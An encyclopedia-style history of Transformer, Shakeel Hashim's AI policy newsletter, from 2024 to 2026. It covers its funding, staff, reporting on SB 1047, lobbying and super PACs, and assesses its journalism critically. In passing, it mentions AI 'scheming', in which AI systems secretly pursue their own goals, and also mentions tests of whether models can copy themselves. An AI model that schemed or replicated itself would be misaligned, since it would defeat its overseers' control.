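# Transformer: how Shakeel Hashim's AI policy newsletter became a news outlet, 2024 to 2026

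## From a private briefing to a public newsletter, 2023 to May 2024

Transformer is a free online publication about artificial intelligence (AI) and the politics around it. It is published on Substack, a newsletter and web publishing service, and is unrelated to the neural-network design of the same name. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist in London, founded and edits it. He and a small staff publish a regular digest of AI news, along with reported features, analysis and opinion pieces by outside writers. In November 2026, for instance, the reporter Veronica Irwin asked in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* whether enough qualified people exist to audit the leading AI companies.

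Transformer began as a weekly summary that Hashim wrote alone and sent out privately. On its About page, the staff say they think society may be close to developing "transformative AI", meaning tools powerful enough to reshape society radically. They do not claim to know how likely this is or when it might happen, only that the chance in the coming decades is big enough to take seriously. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, has published Transformer until now, but in October 2026 Transformer announced that it would leave Tarbell and become an independent organisation.

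### Hashim and Tarbell

Hashim came to AI from business and technology journalism. He had been a digital journalist at News UK and an analyst at Finimize, where he covered business and economics, according to Talking Biz News, a site about the business press. In February 2020 he joined the technology news site Protocol, where he worked as a newsletter producer and growth manager. He became a news editor at The Economist around the start of February 2022, according to Roush (2022), *The Economist hires Hashim as a news editor*.

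Hashim stayed at The Economist for about seven months. That summer the Centre for Effective Altruism hired him as head of communications. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good, and many of its members and donors treat AI risk as a priority. *Some updates in EA communications*, a 2022 post on the movement's online forum, describes his job as handling communications for the whole movement rather than the centre. He would seek coverage in credible outlets and advise the movement's spokespeople on when to talk to journalists. Forum users had complained that nobody was doing this. He also advised many AI safety organisations on communications, so he returned to reporting with working ties to one side of the debates he would cover.

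He was based as a reporter at Tarbell, which funds and trains journalists who cover AI. It is named after Ida Tarbell, the American investigative reporter whose work on Standard Oil helped break up the company. Its main programme, the Tarbell Fellowship, has placed journalists in newsrooms since 2022. In a recruitment notice from mid-2024, Tarbell offered early-career journalists training, a stipend of up to $50,000 and nine months at an outlet such as TIME, MIT Technology Review or The Information. The organisation has since grown considerably, and the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page now lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000. Fellows train for three months before their placements. When Tarbell was about to pledge $10 million for AI coverage in October 2026, Max Tani of the news site Semafor wrote in Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that it was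 close to the AI safety movement.

Hashim was a journalist-in-residence at the Tarbell Center, not a fellow. The residency supports experienced reporters while they study a subject in depth; another resident used it to switch from covering cryptocurrency to AI. By the autumn of 2024 Hashim was also a grants director at Tarbell, which had just started to fund individual reporting projects by freelancers and staff journalists. Tarbell says these grants range from $1,000 to $15,000.

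### The private summary and the gap in AI news

For about a year before May 2024, Hashim sent a weekly summary of AI news to a private list. In Transformer's launch post, he wrote that the summary went to hundreds of AI professionals, including "some of the most powerful people in government ...", but he did not name any of them.

He said he opened the summary to everyone because there were more AI regulatory proposals, product launches, deals, interviews and op-eds each week than anyone could follow, and he had found no other newsletter as comprehensive and as quick to read as he wanted. He added that many of his private readers had told him his was their favourite.

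Some months later, he described the competition more specifically to Daniel Filan in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He said that newsletters from media organisations mostly promoted their own articles, and that others stuck to one area, such as fundraising deals or policy. He wanted a single place that had everything, which meant giving most items no more than a sentence and a link, and the biggest stories a little more.

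In the same interview, Hashim said that far too little money and staff went into covering AI, given how much the subject might come to matter. Filan recorded the interview at a workshop for AI alignment researchers shortly before the US presidential election of November 2024 and published it in January 2025. Hashim acknowledged that there was more AI coverage than he would have expected a couple of years earlier, and that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal all had reporters dedicated to it. But AI reporters kept giving him the impression that they could get to only part of what they wanted to cover. He mainly blamed the news industry's poor finances, but also the speed at which AI was moving, since newsrooms need time to build a specialist desk. Filan asked why AI had no trade press of the kind that pig farmers have. Hashim was less sure about this, but guessed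 that technology had become so important that general newsrooms covered it themselves, as they do politics, whereas no newspaper needs a whole team of farming reporters.

Hashim also complained that many journalists mistook sincere predictions from the AI industry for marketing. Many people in the industry, he said, thought that AI able to do all or nearly all of what a human can do was possible and imminent. Some at the workshop saw a small but real chance that it would arrive by the end of the following year. Most journalists doubted that it was possible at all. Hashim thought they had good grounds for doubt, because scepticism is part of the job and technologists have promised to change the world many times before and have often been wrong. But he also thought the people who believed such AI was imminent had good reasons to.

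Filan found it odd that magazines such as The New Yorker ran sympathetic profiles of people who fear that dangerous AI is coming soon, yet the idea seemed not to affect the rest of the coverage. Hashim said this was because reporters treated such beliefs as a curiosity about the people who held them, which they could describe well without asking what would follow if the beliefs were true.

Hashim's picture of the industry was an impression, drawn partly from conversations at an alignment workshop, where people who expect powerful AI soon are probably more common than elsewhere. Their sincerity does not make them right. The coverage was also less uniform than the two men supposed. Filan was willing to bet that The New York Times had not recently run a big column on whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would be better on catastrophes from advanced AI. According to a note in the transcript,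 a column of that kind appeared a few days after the recording. Hashim's request to reporters does not depend on who is right about timing, because he asked them to treat the arrival of powerful AI as a hypothetical and work through what it would mean for the economy, politics, the climate and the risk of catastrophe.

### The launch in May 2024

Hashim opened the newsletter to the public in mid-May 2024, most probably on Thursday 16 May. The web address of Transformer's first public issue contains that date. In that issue, he announced the opening and listed an AI summit in Seoul for "next Tuesday 21st". The launch post links to the issue as the current week's edition. In the second issue, dated 24 May, he corrected things he had said "last week".

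Later accounts roughly match this timeline. A job advertisement from late 2025, Transformer's *We're hiring a policy reporter*, gives May 2024 as the start and refers to the publication's first 18 months. In Transformer's relaunch post of September 2025, Hashim wrote that he had launched it "a year ago", though it had been sixteen months. He also wrote that his original aim was to help decision-makers "anticipate and steer the impacts of transformative AI". The launch post does not contain the phrase "transformative AI". In 2024 he made a more modest promise of a weekly briefing on what mattered in AI, with a focus on safety, for policymakers and people interested in AI policy, plus an occasional news article or opinion piece.

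Four such pieces went up at the start, and two were reports on individual technology companies. The most substantial was *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army*, for which Hashim went through federal lobbying disclosures. He counted 30 people lobbying on AI for Meta in the first quarter of 2024, half employees and half from seven outside firms. They included a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump and former aides to Senator Chuck Schumer, who was leading the Senate's work on AI rules. By the same method, Meta had no outside lobbyists on AI a year earlier.

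Meta's spending on AI lobbying is harder to determine. The company spent $7.64 million on all lobbying that quarter. Of this, $315,000 went to outside firms that lobbied on AI, but also on other issues. About $6.7 million went on in-house lobbying. Companies do not have to break their spending down by issue, so Hashim could say only that a substantial part of the in-house spending was "likely" about AI, a weakness he acknowledged in the article. He also reported that Microsoft had 68 lobbyists registered to work on AI, more than twice Meta's number. The comparison with advocacy groups is more robust. The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety measures, together had ten registered lobbyists and spent less than $190,000, which is less than Meta spent on its outside firms alone.

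The second company was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike were leaving that week, and Hashim counted eight recent departures of people known for their concern about AI safety. At least one had said he quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Hashim noted that four of the eight did not appear to have signed the November 2023 staff letter calling for Sam Altman's return as chief executive. Another article covered Brian Chau of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future and statements of his that Hashim described as racist and sexist.

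In the fourth piece, *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, Hashim responded to critics of the AI safety movement, such as the researchers Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji. They had accused it of drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased algorithms, towards speculative ones. Hashim, who considered himself part of the safety community, argued that both camps were fighting the wrong opponent. Safety groups were spending more on advocacy than before, but far less than the technology companies, which wanted as few rules as possible. He cited research by the Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, showing that industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023. He urged the two camps to work together, since both had supported the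 EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI.

Hashim's figures support the claim about spending. They give less support to another suggestion in the piece, framed as a question, that companies such as Meta might be deliberately making the quarrel worse. His evidence for that was a remark by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, that people should attend to current problems and not to speculative future risks, which is equally consistent with Clegg being sincere.

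In the launch post, Hashim called Transformer "unashamedly opinionated", like The Economist, and said he saw no point in hiding his views for the sake of "objectivity" when readers could make up their own minds. He believed AI was a very big deal, that governments needed to regulate it, and that the powerful people and companies involved needed more scrutiny.

He then listed his conflicts of interest. Tarbell supported his work, so readers paid nothing. Part of Tarbell's money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), a foundation that funds a great deal of work on AI safety and advocacy. He said neither had any editorial control, but "the potential for bias is there". He also disclosed his time at the Centre for Effective Altruism and his advice to AI safety organisations. This was a fuller account than many newsletters give, but he did not name the organisations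 he had advised, so a reader of the Meta article could not tell whether they included either of the two safety groups in it.

The launch post ended with a promise to aim for complete accuracy and to correct mistakes. The first corrections came a week later. In the first issue, Hashim had written that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to cloud computing, and had asked readers to tell him if he was wrong. He was slightly wrong, because the bill would only give the government the power to do so. He had also repeated a report from the news site Axios that a Senate committee would work on AI bills that Wednesday, but the session did not take place.

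## The one-person newsletter, May 2024 to August 2025

Until the relaunch in September 2025, Hashim wrote almost all of Transformer himself. He published it on Substack, under its own domain and without a paywall. In both early September 2024 and June 2025, the menu had four entries: Home, Weekly Briefing, Analysis and About. The digests went under Weekly Briefing, while reports, explainers and opinion pieces went under Analysis.

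### A Weekly Briefing from July 2024

Transformer's issue of 19 July 2024 is about 1,750 words long and covers around fifty items in seven sections. Hashim was still using the same section order in August 2025.

The "Top stories" section, about a quarter of the issue, had three stories that week. Donald Trump had picked JD Vance, who had spoken up for open-source AI, as his running mate, and a think tank linked to Trump was drafting an executive order on AI. In Britain, the new Labour government had promised AI legislation in the King's Speech without naming a bill. Hashim concluded that a law was coming but probably not soon. The third story was his own report on the American Edge Project, an advocacy group.

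"The discourse" comes next, with six short quotations from politicians, officials, executives and researchers, each with a one-line introduction. In one, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said that money had never been his problem, but the ban on high-end chips was. "Policy" has ten items, from possible new limits on chip equipment sales to China to a proposed rule on robocalls. "Influence" is about lobbying and conflicts of interest. Its main story that week was a report by the news site Pirate Wires that Dan Hendrycks, a leading advocate of California's AI safety bill, had co-founded a company that might profit from it. Hashim included Hendrycks's denial.

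"Industry" has fourteen items, mostly on products, chips and fundraising, and "Moves" lists people changing jobs, including journalists. The issue closes with "Best of the rest", which that week included a paper by OpenAI's disbanded Superalignment team and an app said to detect sexually transmitted infections from photographs.

The July issue comes close to the one sentence per item that Hashim described to Filan. Nearly every item in the last two sections is a single sentence, some only six or seven words long, while the policy and industry items often get a second. Readers could click through for the rest. Some items do little more than recommend an article, such as a Wired overview of AI coding agents, and are useful only to readers who follow the link.

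He could be this quick because other people had done the reporting. Apart from the American Edge story, nearly everything came from outlets such as the Financial Times, Reuters and The Information, or from announcements by companies and governments. Hashim selected the items and commented on them, often in very few words. When Anthropic and the investment firm Menlo Ventures launched a $100 million fund for start-ups, he noted in brackets that it was not new capital. In the issue of 20 September 2024, he told readers to take "policy institute" in an announcement by the venture capital firm General Catalyst to mean "lobbying effort".

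The top of the briefing changed most over the following year. In the summer of 2024, each issue's title was its date. By the end of February 2025, issues had headlines such as "Is AI progress slowing down?", and that summer some opened with an argument in the first person. Hashim began *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, on 4 July 2025, by recounting his mistake in suggesting on Twitter that AI safety groups kept losing every major policy fight. Less than a day after he made that suggestion, a deal between two senators fell apart and the proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed with it.

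Six weeks later, Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* opened with an essay of about 500 words on OpenAI's new model. Hashim wrote that GPT-5 was a decent product, but that by giving that name to a modest upgrade OpenAI had led people to think AI was slowing down, and policymakers would now feel less urgency. His main evidence against a slowdown was that GPT-5 exactly fitted the existing trend found by METR, a research nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Just below the essay, before the usual sections, he quoted new METR research suggesting that many benchmarks may overestimate how useful AI agents are in real work.

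### Rhythm, other writers and readers

The briefing normally came out on a Friday, but not every week. From 12 July to 6 September 2024, Hashim published six issues in nine weeks, with none between 9 August and 6 September. From 28 February to 13 June 2025, he published twelve in sixteen weeks, missing three in a row in April and one in late May. He had nobody to fill in for him, and the gaps look like time off, since they fall in August, before Easter and before a holiday weekend in both Britain and the US.

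The other articles came more often than the "occasional" pace Hashim had promised at launch. Between 21 October and 5 December 2024, Transformer published twelve, almost two a week. They included reports on OpenAI, a defence of compute thresholds (rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power) and a gift guide for people who work in AI policy.

Lynette Bye wrote three of the twelve. Her first article had appeared on 30 July 2024, about ten weeks after the launch, and seems to have been the first by anyone other than Hashim. Garrison Lovely, another journalist, co-wrote an article that September, and Bye shared the byline on a Weekly Briefing in May 2025. In Transformer's relaunch post, Hashim fairly described the old product as "(mostly) one-person".

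Hashim does not seem to have published a subscriber figure during this period. He told Filan that lots of people in AI, lots of journalists and "quite a lot of policymakers" read the newsletter, and in the relaunch post he wrote only that thousands had signed up. The first more precise number came in April 2026, after seven months of growth under the new format, when Transformer (2026) advertised for a head of audience and put the total at over 11,000. None of the twelve issues from the spring of 2025 had more than eleven likes on Substack by mid-June, but likes are a poor measure of readership because people who read by email have little reason to click.

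### The American Edge Project's advertisements

On 15 July 2024, Transformer published *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, Hashim's analysis of advertising by the American Edge Project, which campaigns against technology regulation in the United States. He used Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertising on the company's platforms. Between February and June, the group had spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads against AI regulation, which 6 to 7.5 million people had seen. The ads repeatedly claimed that regulation would harm small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. Many urged people to write to their representatives against unspecified "anti-innovation legislation".

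Hashim traced American Edge's funding through tax records and earlier reporting by CNBC. Meta had given the group $38 million in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. The group received another $47.5 million in 2021–22, but it can keep its donors anonymous, and Hashim could not establish where that money came from. He therefore showed that Meta had funded the group in its early years, but not that it had paid for these ads. In the first quarter of 2024 alone, Meta spent at least forty times as much on lobbying as the ad campaign cost.

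Meta did not respond to Hashim's request for comment. Doug Kelly, American Edge's chief executive, sent a statement saying that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader and that his group was informing people about the threat. He did not mention Meta. Hashim printed the full statement in the article but left it out of his summary in the Weekly Briefing four days later.

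He wrote about the group again in June 2025, in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, while technology lobbyists were pressing Congress to pass the moratorium on state AI laws.

### The promises to the White House

Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Among other things, they promised to "red-team" their models before release, meaning that testers would try to make them misbehave, and to run "bug bounty" programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws. A year later, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Bye examined whether the companies had kept these commitments.

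Her main source was Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses the companies' safety work for a project called AI Lab Watch. He told her that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The promise on bug bounties was so vague that a programme could satisfy it while excluding many problems with the models. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's programme excluded all issues with its models, which Bye counted as a breach. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mentioned such tests.

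A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not test for self-replication specifically, but did assess whether its models could carry out cyber operations on their own. Bye accepted that this ability might be a precursor to self-replication. Several people told her that the commitments were a good first step, faster and more flexible than a law. She disclosed at the end of the article that her partner worked at Google DeepMind.

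Bye did not score the companies systematically, and she relied heavily on one critic for the details. A later academic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues, gives some support to her description of compliance as "patchy". It scored companies on all eight commitments, using their public disclosures, and found large differences between them. But OpenAI, the company Bye criticised most, scored highest, with 83%. This is compatible with Bye's criticism, because a company can disclose more than its rivals and still run a poor bug bounty, but her readers would probably not have expected OpenAI to come first.

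### SB 1047

Transformer's longest-running story in 2024 was SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hashim covered the lobbying against it from the second issue, on 24 May, just after the state senate passed it. He wrote about amendments to it a week later, and in July he reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator had joined several trade groups in trying to stop the bill.

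Hashim published his most forceful article on the bill, written with Garrison Lovely, in the week of 20 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom had ten days left to sign or veto it. Lovely (2024) had already criticised the bill's opponents in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, published in The Nation. Hashim told Filan that people were arguing on Twitter about the opponents' claims and that he wanted something more concrete and better reported.

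In *Lies and deception*, Hashim and Lovely compared those claims with the text of the bill. Andreessen Horowitz had said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for certain hazardous purposes. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty; legislators later lowered the standard to "reasonable care". The firm had also said that an emergency shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said it had never required developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control.

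The article is strongest when it traces how such claims spread. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, repeated the "kill switch" claim in a Fortune op-ed. Several members of Congress made a different error in a letter to Newsom, claiming that the bill would force companies to follow voluntary federal guidance. Nancy Pelosi cited both Li and the letter when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other representatives.

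Y Combinator organised a letter from start-up founders saying that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Like Transformer, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* rejects this claim, because a perjury conviction in California requires knowingly making a false statement.

Elsewhere Hashim and Lovely went further than their evidence. They called the campaign's claims "outright lies", but showing that a statement is false does not show that the speaker knew it was false. They wrote that Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had "confessed" to a lie in an earlier letter to President Biden. In Transformer's issue of 7 June, Hashim had written more carefully that Casado admitted the firm's statements were inaccurate.

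Hashim and Lovely also simplified the question of open source. In May, Hashim had agreed with Wiener about the shutdown rule but warned that other parts of the bill would cause problems for open-source developers. The bill could require safeguards against dangerous modified versions, and nobody knew how to make safeguards permanent once a model was public. Legislators later amended the bill, but Hashim and Lovely did not discuss whether the amendments had solved the problem.

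They also treated conflicts of interest unevenly. They reasonably pointed out that Li had not told Fortune's readers that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. But they cited Hendrycks's part in drafting the bill as proof of expert input without mentioning his company, Gray Swan, which the Weekly Briefing had covered in July. Hendrycks had said then that Gray Swan did not intend to offer the audits the bill would require.

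Andreessen Horowitz and Casado did not respond to a request for comment. Hashim and Lovely printed no reply from Li and did not mention asking her for one. But the firm had already answered similar criticism from Wiener in a letter to him dated 2 August, arguing that the bill would hold back innovation and investment and weaken America's position in AI (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Hashim and Lovely did not mention the letter, but they acknowledged that there was a reasonable case against the bill and named two writers who had made it.

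Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. According to a California State Senate press release, he then convened a group of experts to advise on rules for advanced AI, with Li as one of its leaders. When the group published a draft report in March 2025, Hashim called it "surprisingly good" in his headline.

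## The 2025 relaunch and the growth of a newsroom, September 2025 to December 2026

In September 2025, Hashim told readers that Transformer was becoming a team of reporters and editors covering "the power and politics of AI". He called the new version Transformer 2.0. In the relaunch post, he said it aimed to be "the definitive source for coverage of transformative AI".

The Weekly Briefing would continue, with a few design changes from that Friday, and the team would publish many more reported features and analysis pieces on the website. Hashim promised that, by default, subscribers would be emailed only the briefing and one article a week, occasionally two. Readers who wanted everything would have to visit the homepage or follow Transformer on social media.

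The site stayed on Substack. Substack was still generating the site's feed in April 2026, and bylines in the 4 December 2026 issue link to the writers' Substack profiles. The site's staff, its sections and the amount of original reporting did change.

In one of the first articles, Jonathan Stein looked at whether checking the location of AI chips could stop smuggling, an idea with support from both parties in Congress but not from trade groups. In another, James Ball, a Pulitzer Prize winner, wrote about the debate over AI's environmental impact, which Hashim described as "often misguided". A week earlier, Nikita Ostrovsky had explained why a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute had criticised the tests other researchers use to detect "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. Celia Ford, the only staff member of the four, covered the fight over SB 53, the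 California bill that followed the vetoed SB 1047.

### Hiring

Three people joined Hashim at the relaunch. Jasper Jackson became managing editor, running daily operations and editing the work of staff and freelancers. He had been technology editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and had earlier worked at the New Statesman and The Guardian. Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had held fellowships at Vox and Wired, became the San Francisco Bay Area reporter. Jamie Condliffe, a former editor at The New York Times and Protocol, took charge of opinion pieces by outside writers.

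Transformer nevertheless described itself as a three-person newsroom at the end of 2025, in a job advertisement and in the year's last briefing, Hashim's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). That number is correct only if it excludes Condliffe, which suggests he works part-time or on contract.

That advertisement was for a senior policy reporter in or near Washington, at $90,000 to $120,000 a year. Transformer wanted someone to break news on bills, lobbying and executive orders, and listed being "sympathetic to Transformer's core mission and views" among the qualities of a good candidate. A publication with a declared outlook can reasonably ask for this, but it makes the newsroom less likely to hire a reporter who thinks the outlook is wrong. The job went to Veronica Irwin, a freelancer who had covered cryptocurrency regulation. Roush (2026) reported her appointment on 3 February in *Transformer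 hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter*, and her name was on the Weekly Briefing three days later.

With Irwin, the newsroom had four people. On 9 April 2026, Transformer advertised its first non-editorial job, a head of audience who would start that summer and take over social media, advertising and reader data analysis. In autumn 2025, it had sought only a social media contractor, in a notice at the end of Hashim's *We’re all behind The Curve*. By October 2026, Transformer's staff page listed Oliver Kemp, a former audience editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, as head of audience. Of the other five people on the page, Jackson had also worked at the Bureau, and Hashim, Condliffe and Irwin had all worked at Protocol.

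As the staff grew, the briefing stopped depending on Hashim. Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026) wrote *Think people hate AI now?* without him in late August 2026, and Irwin (2026) wrote *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* alone the following week. The briefing still stops for holidays, as it did for Thanksgiving in 2026.

### Sections, opinion pieces and the campaign finance tracker

By early 2026, four subject sections had replaced "Analysis" in the menu: Policy, Industry, Capabilities + Risks, and Society. The menu also had Opinion and the Weekly Briefing.

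The move into original news was clearest in the policy section, which in its first months carried three stories that Transformer labelled exclusive. In October 2025, it reported that Adam Beaumont, a former AI chief at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, would become interim director of the UK AI Security Institute. In November, it published a draft executive order by President Trump that would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In December, it reported on private negotiations in which New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety bill, with language from California's SB 53.

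Transformer's output grew less than its staff. In mid-March 2026, its homepage showed six articles published between 2 and 13 March, besides two briefings. That is three articles a week, compared with almost two in the autumn of 2024. The briefings of 16 October, 23 October and 20 November 2026 list two, three and one articles respectively. These counts exclude special projects, such as a series on AI in the 2028 presidential election that Transformer published at a separate web address in the first week of December, with seven articles and its own poll.

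Freelancers do much of the reporting outside the briefing. One of them, Dan Kagan-Kans, wrote *The left is missing out on AI*, which had 299 likes on the March homepage. No other article there had more than 51.

The opinion section opened the day after the relaunch with an article by Rumman Chowdhury and Mala Kumar. Hashim wanted experts with different perspectives to debate each other there. Later contributors included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who called for a moratorium on superintelligence research. The section was small at first; the four latest pieces on the March homepage had appeared over eleven weeks.

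The writers' professions and countries varied more than their views on whether AI needs rules. In autumn 2025, when Transformer covered the industry's campaign against the RAISE Act, it ran an article by Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the bill, and listed none by an opponent that week. For the 2028 series, it paired a Republican member of Congress, Nathaniel Moran, with a Democrat, Lori Trahan. Each argued that their own party should offer voters safeguards on AI, though Moran wanted safeguards that would still let America move fast.

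The AI Campaign Finance Tracker was the main new feature of 2026. It probably opened in the week of 6 March, when it first appeared in a briefing's subtitle, as it was not in the menu around the beginning of February. It covers political committees that spend money on elections because of AI, and each committee has its own page, filed under its Federal Election Commission (FEC) number. In October, Hashim used the page for Guardrails Alliance, a committee that favours AI safety rules, as a source on its spending. The committee had spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom an industry-backed group supported.

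The tracker can only be as up to date as the filings it uses. In the same October article, Hashim noted that another industry committee, Building the Future, had reported no donations but had just spent $400,000. He concluded that it must have raised the money after the reporting period ended on 30 September, in which case its donors would stay unknown until the next filing.

### The Weekly Briefing in late 2026

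The briefing of 4 December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), has a very different format from the fifty-item digest of 2024. It opens with "Need to know", three one-sentence items for people who will read no further. That week's items covered congressional hearings with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a warning from the National Security Agency to upgrade cryptography, and a White House deadline for AI companies to hire outside safety auditors.

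The next section, "The big story", is a signed essay of a little under 500 words. In it, Hashim compared three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Trahan's FRONTIER Act had no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim thought the SAFE AI Act was the strongest, but he considered 18 months a very long wait for most of it to take effect.

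The essay usefully explains how the bills differ, and Hashim makes his preference plain. He called their introduction "an immensely positive sign" and did not discuss what the companies or other critics might say against them. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published two weeks earlier, had as its big story an essay by Hashim advising the AI safety community. Some members had given up on legislation because they expected AI to start improving itself within months. Hashim called this defeatist and said that American states might act faster than Congress. Readers outside that community can follow the argument, but it is not really addressed to them.

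The December issue then has "Also notable", a second signed commentary, on the Nvidia hearings. The October and November issues did not include this section. "This week on Transformer" lists the site's new articles with a line on each, so the briefing advertises the rest of the publication as well as serving as a digest. Hashim had once criticised other newsletters for promoting their own articles, but his list is usually short and appears alongside material from elsewhere.

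Transformer kept "The discourse" from 2024, but the quotations became longer and sometimes include people's replies to one another. In the 23 October issue, *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), the section followed an exchange about Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI bill. Nathan Calvin complained that the bill would make it harder for courts to stop dangerous AI development. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic replied that the company was still working to strengthen it, and Calvin responded.

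### Subscribers and citations

Transformer said in its April 2026 advertisement that it had over 11,000 subscribers, had grown particularly in Washington, and wanted more than 20,000 subscribers by the end of the year. It was also paying for LinkedIn advertisements, so some of this growth came from paid promotion.

AIWI, a group that campaigns on whistleblowing in the AI industry, gave a higher figure for an earlier date. When it noted an article that quoted its founder, it described Transformer as having "over 13,000 subscribers (December 2, 2025)". The two figures can hardly both be right if they count the same thing. AIWI may have included people who follow Transformer on Substack without getting its emails, or the date may be the article's and the count from a later day. Transformer's own figure is safer to use, because Transformer can see its subscriber list and had good reason to give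 job applicants the largest honest number.

No newer subscriber total seems to be public. In the October issue, Hashim and colleagues mentioned an "enviable subscriber list" that included staff in Congress, the executive branch and the leading AI companies, but they gave no number, so it is unclear whether Transformer was close to its target of 20,000 by early December. Reaching the target meant adding about 9,000 readers in under nine months, and the head of audience was not due to start until the summer.

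Transformer's claims about who reads it are plausible but hard to check. Members of Congress write for it and OpenAI spokespeople answer its questions, so at least some people in both places know it well, but this doesn't show how many of them read it or how often.

In late 2025, Transformer also listed The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times, Politico, Axios, The Verge, Vox and TechCrunch as outlets that had cited it. In October 2026, it claimed "regular citations" from The New York Times, The New Yorker, The Washington Post and many others. It gave no titles or dates in either case, so readers cannot tell whether these outlets relied on its reporting or quoted Hashim as a commentator. Hashim wrote an article on Trump's AI policy for The Guardian in September 2026, which he mentioned in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026). The article shows that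 a major newspaper values his opinion, but it is not a citation of Transformer's journalism.

### Leading the Future and Greg Brockman's donation

The best case for Transformer's influence concerns Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That month, Hashim wrote that its aim was to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation".

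In March 2026, Transformer published *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. It drew on interviews with 18 people, several of whom admired him. That month Irwin also examined Build American AI, a group funded by Leading the Future that was promoting its list of more than 500,000 supporters. She found that the group had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them.

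In June, Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* examined who controlled the super PAC. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI had said that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with the two men who ran Leading the Future, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. A spokesman for the super PAC replied that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all the decisions and that OpenAI had never given it money. An OpenAI spokeswoman said Lehane had been consulted when the group was starting but was not currently involved.

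Leamer's remark is good evidence that donors had influence, and it is hard to reconcile with the super PAC's statement. It does not show that OpenAI as a company had influence. OpenAI's *our views on ai policy and political advocacy* says that the company has not donated to any super PAC and that employees who gave money or advice spoke for themselves. Even if this is true, people may reasonably wonder how separate the company is from a group that its president finances and its head of global affairs advised.

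Many OpenAI employees were unhappy about the connection. The New York Times reported on 30 September that Brockman was withdrawing his support. He and his wife had promised $50 million in total, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). He told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The second $25 million was a lot of money for Leading the Future, which had spent $28.4 million in total by mid-October, including $8.2 million against Bores, who lost his race for Congress.

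Two days after the Times report, Semafor published *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* by Lovely (2026), a fuller account based on internal Slack messages. It credits the staff with making him back down. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) linked to the Semafor article and added that Transformer's reporting had "reportedly" fuelled the backlash, "at least in part".

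That modest claim is believable, because Transformer had written about Lehane and the super PAC for months before Brockman changed his mind. But the evidence for it is not very independent, because Semafor's reporter, Garrison Lovely, had written *Lies and deception* with Hashim in 2024, which the briefing did not mention. OpenAI's management was also already responding to the issue by 1 June, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a draft of the company's statement on political advocacy.

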